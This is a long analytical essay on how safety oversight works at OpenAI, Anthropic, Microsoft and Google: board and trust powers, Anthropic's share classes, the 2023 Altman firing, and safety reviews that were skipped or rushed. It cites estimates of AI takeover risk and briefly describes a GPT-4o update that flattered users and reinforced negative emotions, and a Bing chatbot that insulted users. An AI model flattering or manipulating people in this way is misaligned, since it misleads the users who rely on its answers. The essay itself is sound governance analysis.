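In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He can observe meetings of the company's board but not vote, so he appears to be the second nonprofit-only director whom OpenAI had promised to name within a year of the restructuring. Like the other SSC members, he has another job, advising the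 US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Christiano's presence should make the committee more likely to know the facts for itself, because he can judge technical evidence that a retired general or a former media executive might have to take on trust. He also has more reason than most to check it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but called these rough statements of belief. He was encouraged that the other SSC members took the problem seriously. He also thought outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify, which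 the SSC's two unexplained delays don't allow.

One expert cannot control the committee's decisions. If the four members from 2025 all remain, Christiano and Kolter are two of its five members, and the other three sit on the company's board.

By November Christiano was more worried. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reported his view that companies should pause work on better training algorithms until their security can prevent theft. He thought improving security would take months, possibly a year. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and admitted that few people share his view.

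If he persuaded the rest of the SSC, it would have good grounds to take up the issue, because clause 9 gives it oversight of OpenAI's security practices in model development. Whether it could order the research to stop would depend on the contract behind its approval right. OpenAI had to give that contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

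## Control through the appointment and removal of directors

A power to halt a release affects one model and removes no one from their job. The power to appoint and remove directors is broader, but it is hard to use against a single launch. Trustees who choose most of a company's directors might learn on a Monday that management will release a dangerous model on Friday. They could not forbid the release. They could urge their directors to oppose it and, if those directors refused, remove them and look for replacements. The new directors would then have to understand the dispute, outvote their colleagues and order the chief executive to stop the release. If the chief executive ignored the order, the board's last resort would be dismissal, and by then customers might have been using the model for weeks.

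The power to appoint and remove directors works better before a decision than after it, because directors know who can remove them and trustees can pick people who already take the risks seriously. Careful selection therefore raises Aghion and Tirole's α, the overlap in aims, but it does much less to raise E, the chance that directors know the facts for themselves.

Removing a director is also so drastic that those who hold the right may hesitate to use it over one model. OpenAI's board used it in November 2023, but not because of a model.

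### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered Altman a job. Investors also pressed the board. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

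The directors gave way because OpenAI's value lay largely in staff who could leave together, and if they had, the nonprofit would have controlled very little. Investors had no vote on the dismissal, no court reversed it, and nobody else formally overruled the board. But a board that dismisses a chief executive needs staff who will work for the successor. Most of OpenAI's staff wanted the chief executive to stay, and the board had given them only one vague sentence to explain the dismissal.

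A later independent review found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, rather than because of concerns about product safety. This makes it hard to treat the episode as a defeat of safety by commercial interests. The review also accepted that the board had acted within its discretion, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. We therefore don't know how employees would have reacted if the directors had shown them test results for a dangerous model, and some might have backed the board.

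The case shows that a valid right can fail within days if the organisation won't accept its use. Smaller interventions may be easier to accept, since employees can wait out a delay of a few weeks without choosing between their board and their chief executive. Kolter recalled no pushback when the SSC delayed particular models.

Since the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. This power is wider than that of Anthropic's trust, but many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

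### The design of Anthropic's trust

In 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which gives people who are neither directors nor investors power over some of its directors. Under corporate law, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public can't make them do so. The company expected AI to bring unusually large harms and benefits to people who have no contract with its developers, so it wanted some directors to answer to a stockholder with no money at stake.

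That stockholder is a trust with five trustees. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead of particular people. Under the agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The lawyers mention no similar right for the public. An outsider who thinks the trustees are ignoring danger may therefore have no legal remedy, even though a large investor who thinks they are ignoring profit may have one.

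Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees now elect their own successors but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

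Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now sits on OpenAI's SSC. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that in October Stubbs joined Shah, Ben Bernanke (a former Federal Reserve chair) and Richard Fontaine (who heads a national security think tank). That left one seat empty, which Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had given up in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

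Cuéllar's move shows a weakness in the trustees' independence. They have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, but a trustee who might want a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Nothing in Kahn's report suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. A waiting period between the two roles would remove doubt about whether the prospect of a job influences trustees.

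### Four seats out of seven

The trust received its power in stages. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that a gradual handover would leave time to correct mistakes. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the final stage to November 2024.

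The trustees took much longer to fill the seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. He joined Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the software executive Jay Kreps. Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). The trust therefore had all four of its directors in place for less than two months in nearly two years.

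Four trust directors can outvote the other three, but if one of the four seats is vacant, they can only tie. Under the company's pre-offering certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. While the trustees left Kreps's seat empty, Dario Amodei therefore had the casting vote in any dispute between the trust's directors and the rest of the board.

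Filling the seat doesn't guarantee a majority against a launch either. Suppose the other three directors all want to release a model, and each of the trust's four would vote to stop it with probability 0.9. If the four decide independently, they all vote to stop it with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the release goes ahead about one time in three. Directors who discuss the case beforehand will probably vote together more often, but the chance that all four vote to stop the release can't exceed 0.9.

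### What the public offering changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and went public on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how some of them work.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
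| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes together | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

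Only Class T votes on the trust's four directors, so the founders' 50.1% does not let them outvote the trust on those seats. Class F decides general shareholder questions and, together with Class A, elects the other three directors. A Reuters report, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), identified two of the three as Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The company had not yet named the third.

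Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but they can do so without losing their votes. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a serious disagreement between founders about safety could leave the decision to investors. Class F ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while Class T has no expiry date.

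These rules would complicate any attempt by the trust's directors to dismiss Dario Amodei. Altman lost his board seat when OpenAI's board fired him, but Amodei could lose his job and remain a director, because the founders help to elect him. He might also keep his share in the founders' vote. Reuters lists quitting, death, selling too many shares and removal for "cause" as grounds for leaving the founders' company, and a dispute over a model's safety might not count as cause.

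According to another Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### Who can override the trust

In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers described three ways of changing the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong.

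Earlier reports put that supermajority at 85%. Longterm Wiki traces the figure to an older version of Anthropic's certificate, which also allowed 75% of the founders' voting common stock as an alternative. But the 85% figure may not apply to the public company. In the certificate that Anthropic amended in September 2026, loops found no clause allowing other shareholders to override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, along with supermajorities of several share classes. Because of this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The offering then changed the voting arrangements again.

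Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees presumably take part through Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections. On this reading, the power to overrule the trust is held mainly by people inside the company. That would ease an older worry that Amazon and Google might use their large stakes to help remove the trust, because the stock they hold as partners now carries almost no votes.

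Much then depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave, without a formal vote. Anthropic's staff would have a formal role in a similar dispute. They might defend the trust, particularly if they joined the company for its stated concern for safety. But they work with the founders and may never have met the trustees, and those who own ordinary shares would lose money if a long delay hurt the company. A bare majority might follow the founders within days, so a three-quarters requirement would give the trustees more time to make their case.

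### What trustees know before a launch

Some press reports say the trust has a direct veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can delay or stop a model's release.

Under the prospectus, however, Class T carries no vote on general stockholder matters apart from its power over directors. Popular AI reports that the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. (Tangermann's article is unreliable on this point because it attributes the founders' voting control to the trust, when it comes from Class F.) The trustees can press for a halt, but they need the board to order one. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen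 an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

The trustees have a right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although Anthropic may withhold confidential customer information or refuse a request whose cost clearly outweighs its benefit. They also receive advance notice of certain actions without asking. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model, which probably means handing it to another organisation rather than selling access to it. For ordinary launches, Anthropic's 2025 safety policy required executives to send the trust reports. These gave trustees a chance to object, but the company could launch without waiting for their answer.

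Reuters presents Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, as the company's own choice and does not mention the trustees, so its report is not evidence that they influenced the decision. If they privately encouraged the restriction, they did so as advisers. To learn how much influence their advice has, an outsider would need a case in which management wanted a wide release and the trustees persuaded it not to proceed.

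### Is the trust a safety body?

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told The Verge that he did not have strong hopes for the trust after the public offering because the trustees lack authority over daily decisions. A former Anthropic employee told the same outlet that the trust had no "meaningful power". Both remarks are opinions about the trust's design, and Tangermann, who relays them, gives no example of the trustees trying to stop something and failing.

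Mowshowitz complains more narrowly that the trust resembles a body for good governance rather than one for AI safety. Its membership supports this. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are supposed to have expertise, but unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees in October 2026 had built a career in it. Stubbs advises the US government on defence and technology, so he may be able to help with technical evidence, but judging whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities is a specialised skill.

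In 2023 Anthropic said it expected its board to make the important decisions about advanced AI and did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary ones. It intended the trust for extreme situations and long-range problems. For example, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully, or to secure them against theft by foreign governments, instead of racing to be first. In a 2026 announcement, Anthropic described much the same job for the trust, choosing directors and advising the company's leaders. Morley and colleagues call the arrangement a "modest experiment".

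The power to replace four of seven directors is a fair answer to the charge that the trust is powerless, because whoever holds it can eventually replace the chief executive. It is less useful to a safety researcher who objects to a launch next week. That researcher's best hope is the board's safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both owe their seats to the trust, but Reuters does not mention that their committee can halt a release, a power that OpenAI's SSC has.

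Legal scholars have begun to ask what would make such an arrangement last. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Fortune that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (*Berkeley Law professor*, 2026). Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed on a podcast what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit (*Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, 2026).

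Part of the difficulty is relying on trustees who have no financial stake. They gain nothing by giving up the mission for money, but they also lose nothing if they are inattentive, whereas an investor who ignores a failing company loses money. The lawyers who designed the trust tried to keep trustees alert with one-year terms, so that their colleagues would reassess them often. Short terms also weaken a trustee who wants to do something unpopular. A trustee who pressed for the removal of a well-liked director, for example, would need the other trustees' votes within a year to keep the seat.

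## Safety reviews that were bypassed or cut short

Trustees and directors rarely test a model themselves. They depend on somebody lower in the company having reviewed it, and a right of review can fail even though nobody takes it away:

- The people launching a model never submit it.
- They submit it so late that the reviewer has no time to test it properly.
- They decide that this model, or this type of harm, falls outside what the reviewer has to check.
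- The reviewer reports a serious problem and management launches anyway.

Management and safety reviewers openly disagree only when management overrules a reported problem. If the review is skipped or cut short instead, a reviewer can hold a veto and never get the chance to use it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, so either company could release a dangerous model to the public. To address this, they shared a review board, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), whose procedures Microsoft (2023) dated to 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product. The companies' staff documented for the board the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them.

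OpenAI (2023) wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy" such models, and that GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify. On paper, this gave the board a veto over deployment, which is more than OpenAI later gave its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but the board had no say over training. Neither company named the board's members in these accounts, or explained what would happen if the two sides disagreed or a chief executive wanted to lift a block. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests the early reviews were fairly informal.

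The DSB's current role is unclear. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee but did not mention the DSB.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 to Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described the incident in *Musk v. Altman*. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but objected that the company needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more dangerous.

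When The New York Times reported the allegation in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian trials had used GPT-4. The company then confirmed that it had run a small trial with an early version of the model without prior DSB review. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance the company from the events at issue. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), the lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present for them.

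Someone at Microsoft may have seen a small trial as preparation for a review rather than as a release that needed one. That view is hard to reconcile with the companies' own rule, which applied before a model's first release, because members of the public were already using this model. They may not have known they were using it. Semafor reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had not initially disclosed its chatbot test in India.

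OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Altman. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board at the time, confirmed in a deposition that this was one of the reasons for firing him. The directors also didn't know beforehand about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner discovered from screenshots on Twitter. They could not have used their powers to object to either launch because they learned of both afterward.

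### Three features and GPT-4 Turbo

Two other disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about the DSB. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, reports that in winter 2022 he told OpenAI's directors the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In deposition excerpts published in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), McCauley agreed that this contributed to Altman's firing. Her answer is good evidence of what the directors believed but weaker evidence of what the DSB had approved, which the DSB's records would settle.

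On a podcast covered by Fortune (2024), Toner complained more broadly that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor responded that the independent review had found that product safety was not behind the firing. That doesn't really answer her complaint, because a chief executive who misreports the outcome of a safety review weakens the board's oversight even if the product is harmless.

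Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

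Two other witnesses seem to support her, but neither does so independently. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, included the episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he admitted that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about it. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether he knew if GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or if Altman had opposed that, he did not know. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots.

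According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which conflicts with Murati's testimony. If she is right, the review was nearly skipped, and it took place because she checked what Altman had told her. Her testimony doesn't explain why Altman's account differed from Kwon's, and Altman may have misunderstood Kwon.

The episode also shows why the person who wants to launch a model shouldn't also report whether it needs a review. OpenAI has since given the SAG the final decision in unclear cases, but the group can only rule on models it is told about.

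### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI gave its safety staff only about a week to test GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. The Washington Post reported two months later, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that employees felt pressure to finish by a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the test results.

An OpenAI representative conceded that the schedule had put the testers under pressure, but said that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. The company denied cutting corners. If the tests turned up anything alarming, its fallback was to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

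The fallback was a good idea because the testers could reject the new version without cancelling the event, so executives would have had less reason to argue. But it depended on a week being long enough for alarming behaviour to show up.

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had worked from incomplete data, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model "medium" for persuasion, which permitted release under its rules at the time. The Journal's sources may have been describing the same borderline result. But OpenAI did not publish the assessment until August, three months after the launch, so outsiders could not have checked the work before the release.

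### From six months to a few days

OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts who tried to make GPT-4 misbehave over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used it to suggest a new nerve agent, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023).

In April 2025 the same newspaper, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI gave staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason through problems in steps. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

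The newspaper also found that testers often examined an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI replied that the versions were practically identical, that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing months could matter. Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw, that testers are equally likely to stumble on it on any given day, and that such flaws take 30 days to surface on average. The chance of finding it within T days is then

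P(T) = 1 − e^(−T/30)

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 30 | 63% |
| 60 | 86% |
| 180 | over 99% |

The 30-day average is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured figure. With that average, about one flaw in seven would take more than two months to find, so the GPT-4 tester's experience would not be unusual.

Short tests can also look more successful than they are. If a model has ten such flaws, and testers find each independently, a week of testing has a 90% chance of finding at least one. The team will probably find something, fix it and feel that the process worked, but on average about eight flaws will remain at launch.

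Even a committee that can block a release learns much less from a clean report after one week of testing than from the same report after six months. Suppose the committee initially thought there was a 50% chance of a serious flaw. A clean week lowers that to about 44%, whereas six clean months lower it to well under 1%. A committee that must decide after a week therefore relies mostly on what it believed before the tests began.

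### The update that felt off

The formula assumes testers are looking for the right problems. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post-mortem the following week, OpenAI explained that the standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although some staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the new version based on the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

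It then changed its launch rules:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, as other safety risks do.
- OpenAI will act on testers' impressions and indirect measurements even when trials with users look good.
- Somebody must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who can report problems.

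These changes make it harder to dismiss a tester's concerns for lack of numerical evidence. However, they don't give testers a veto, and OpenAI did not say who would settle a dispute between a worried tester and a product manager with favorable metrics.

Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk to check for under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2025). Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle manipulation through the terms of service, partly because it is hard to measure before release.

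The change probably didn't cause the sycophancy failure, since flattering one user is different from manipulating a population. But both show how much a safety review depends on its list of risks. A safety group with a veto over the listed risks can do little about others, and management can shorten the list without overruling anyone.

### When management hears the warning and launches

Microsoft publicly launched the new Bing in February 2023 despite a warning from OpenAI. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI had cautioned that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange responses. Within days of the launch, the chatbot was insulting some users and declaring its love for one. It is odd that OpenAI needed to warn Microsoft, because the companies had a joint board that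 could withhold approval. Microsoft has said that the review process covered GPT-4, so the board may have approved a launch that some people at OpenAI thought premature.

Google's launch of its Bard chatbot a month later is a clearer case. The New York Times reported that two reviewers in the company's responsible innovation group had recommended blocking the release because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the Times, their director, Jen Gennai, edited their review to remove the recommendation and play down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks that the reviewers had left out. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to recommend for or against release, because Bard was an experiment.

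Gennai's argument about experiments could excuse almost any launch, since companies often introduce new AI products as previews. Even if she was right about the reviewers' role, the edit did more damage than rejecting their advice would have, because the executives deciding on Bard may not have known that anyone on the safety team wanted to stop it, and so could not ask why.

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages from a child-safety lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. In them, safety staff objected to chatbot companions that could engage in romantic or sexual talk with minors. According to the filing, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg allowed minors to use the companions, and staff attributed the rejection of parental controls to him. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. The messages give Zuckerberg's views mostly second-hand, a weakness they share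 with Sutskever's memo, but they record that staff gave a specific warning before the launch.

### Whether faster tests and staged releases make up the time

OpenAI defends shorter reviews by arguing that a week of testing now includes far more work than it did in 2023. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, with weeks of human testing and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated testing, according to India Gazette's *OpenAI names ex-Uber India head Prabhjeet Singh as India MD*. With 10,000 GPUs running at once, 700,000 GPU-hours would take less than three days.

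Under the formula, testers would have to find flaws about 26 times as fast to match six months of GPT-4-style testing in one week. That may well be possible for some flaws. OpenAI used its automated tests on Sol to harden the protections against misuse, and a computer can try thousands of variations on an attack overnight. Such a speedup is less likely for flaws that a person has to notice and recognize as strange, as with the flattering update. If automation makes half of all flaws 26 times quicker to find and does nothing for the rest, a week of testing would catch about 60% of all flaws. That is three times the share caught without automation, but still well short of what six months would catch.

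Sherwood News interviewed people who had tested OpenAI's models, and most of them thought that the company took safety seriously and that its process was robust. Their view carries some weight because they saw the process from the inside, but they couldn't know what they had missed.

The other part of the defence is that a company can keep looking for problems after release. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that there are limits to what anyone can learn in a laboratory. Its approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", is to release a model, watch how people use it, and improve the safeguards. Through monitoring, it has caught abuse, including by state-backed groups that it exposed jointly with Microsoft. A company can also release a model to a few hundred customers first and continue testing while few people are at risk.

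Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, supports releasing models in stages but worries about how the company uses the argument for doing so. Fortune (2025) reported that he objected to OpenAI's account of how it had released GPT-2, an early language model, and feared that the company would treat concerns as alarmist until there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A reviewer with one week would find it almost impossible to gather that much evidence.

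A staged release also needs someone who reads the early reports and can stop the next stage. The Indian trial of Bing was in effect a first stage, and Semafor found that early testers had reported problems with the chatbot before the worldwide launch. It is unclear whether those testers were using GPT-4 or an older model. OpenAI also ran a small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. That trial made matters worse because users' approval helped persuade the company that the testers' doubts were unimportant.

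GPT-5.6 faced a stronger check, from the government. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reported that the White House demanded safety checks before the launch and that Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. OpenAI therefore couldn't widen the preview on its own.

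## Control of compute, headcount and launch dates

OpenAI's testers had about a week with GPT-4o because executives had already picked the launch date. Management usually decides when a safety review is due, how much computing power ("compute") the tests can use, how many people run them and which version of the model testers can examine. A chief executive who controls these things can keep a safety team from testing a model properly without overruling the team's decisions.

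In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this lowers E, the reviewer's chance of knowing the facts. Their model assumes that the superior chooses how hard to investigate. When management sets the reviewer's testing budget, the people under review make much of that choice instead.

### Ten tests and a budget for four

Suppose a safety team can block a model until it passes ten evaluations, but has the resources to run only four before a fixed launch date. If each evaluation independently has a 5% chance of exposing a serious problem, the chance before testing that the model would fail at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it passes the first four, the chance that it would fail at least one of the other six is still 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

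The team can approve the model and accept that 26% chance, or it can block the launch. If it blocks, the chief executive will ask what the team has found, and the team will have to say it has found nothing. If the first four evaluations took two weeks, the other six will take three more weeks at the same pace. People waiting for the launch will blame the safety team for the delay, although the budget caused it. The team still has its veto, but it could lose the whole company's goodwill by using it this way a few times.

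The remaining risk also depends on which four tests the team can afford. Suppose that four of the ten each have a 10% chance of exposing a problem and the other six each have a 1% chance, so that the total risk starts at about 38%. If the model passes the four 10% tests, the remaining risk is about 6%. If the team can pay for only four of the 1% tests and the model passes them, the remaining risk is still about 36%. The team could easily end up with only the 1% tests, because tests for the worst dangers may need laboratory work or long runs with human experts, which cost more.

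### What OpenAI promised in 2023

The best-documented dispute over a safety team's resources concerns Superalignment, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

That sentence leaves the timing open. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

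The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" limited it to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute had doubled every year, that amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. If the promise meant 5% a year, the share would have fallen from 5% to about 0.6% after three years with the same growth.

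OpenAI also did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. In the announcement, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to help solve the problem. OpenAI could therefore have counted other teams' work on the problem towards the 20%.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received much less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

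Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in The New Yorker that the team's share was 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That fits the least generous reading of the promise, in which most of the compute would have come in the fourth year. We can't test that reading, because OpenAI disbanded the team in its first year.

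The sources disagree about when the compute shortage began. Five said the team's access got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to fire Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team may have lost compute because Sutskever had lost an internal fight. He never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, and according to the sources nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

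In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned two days later, citing compute among other complaints. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

In OpenAI's defense, a team of 25 might not have been able to use a fifth of the company's 2023 compute well, and a research manager could sensibly have held chips back until the team had experiments ready. Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike by describing an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. But the team was asking for chips and not getting them, and one source said the shortage stopped its more ambitious projects.

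Superalignment was a research team and did not approve launches, so its shortage of resources didn't stop anyone from vetoing one. A testing team would be vulnerable in the same way if it depended on a quarterly budget and needed executives' permission for anything extra.

### Reorganising the safety teams

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly since then. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety.

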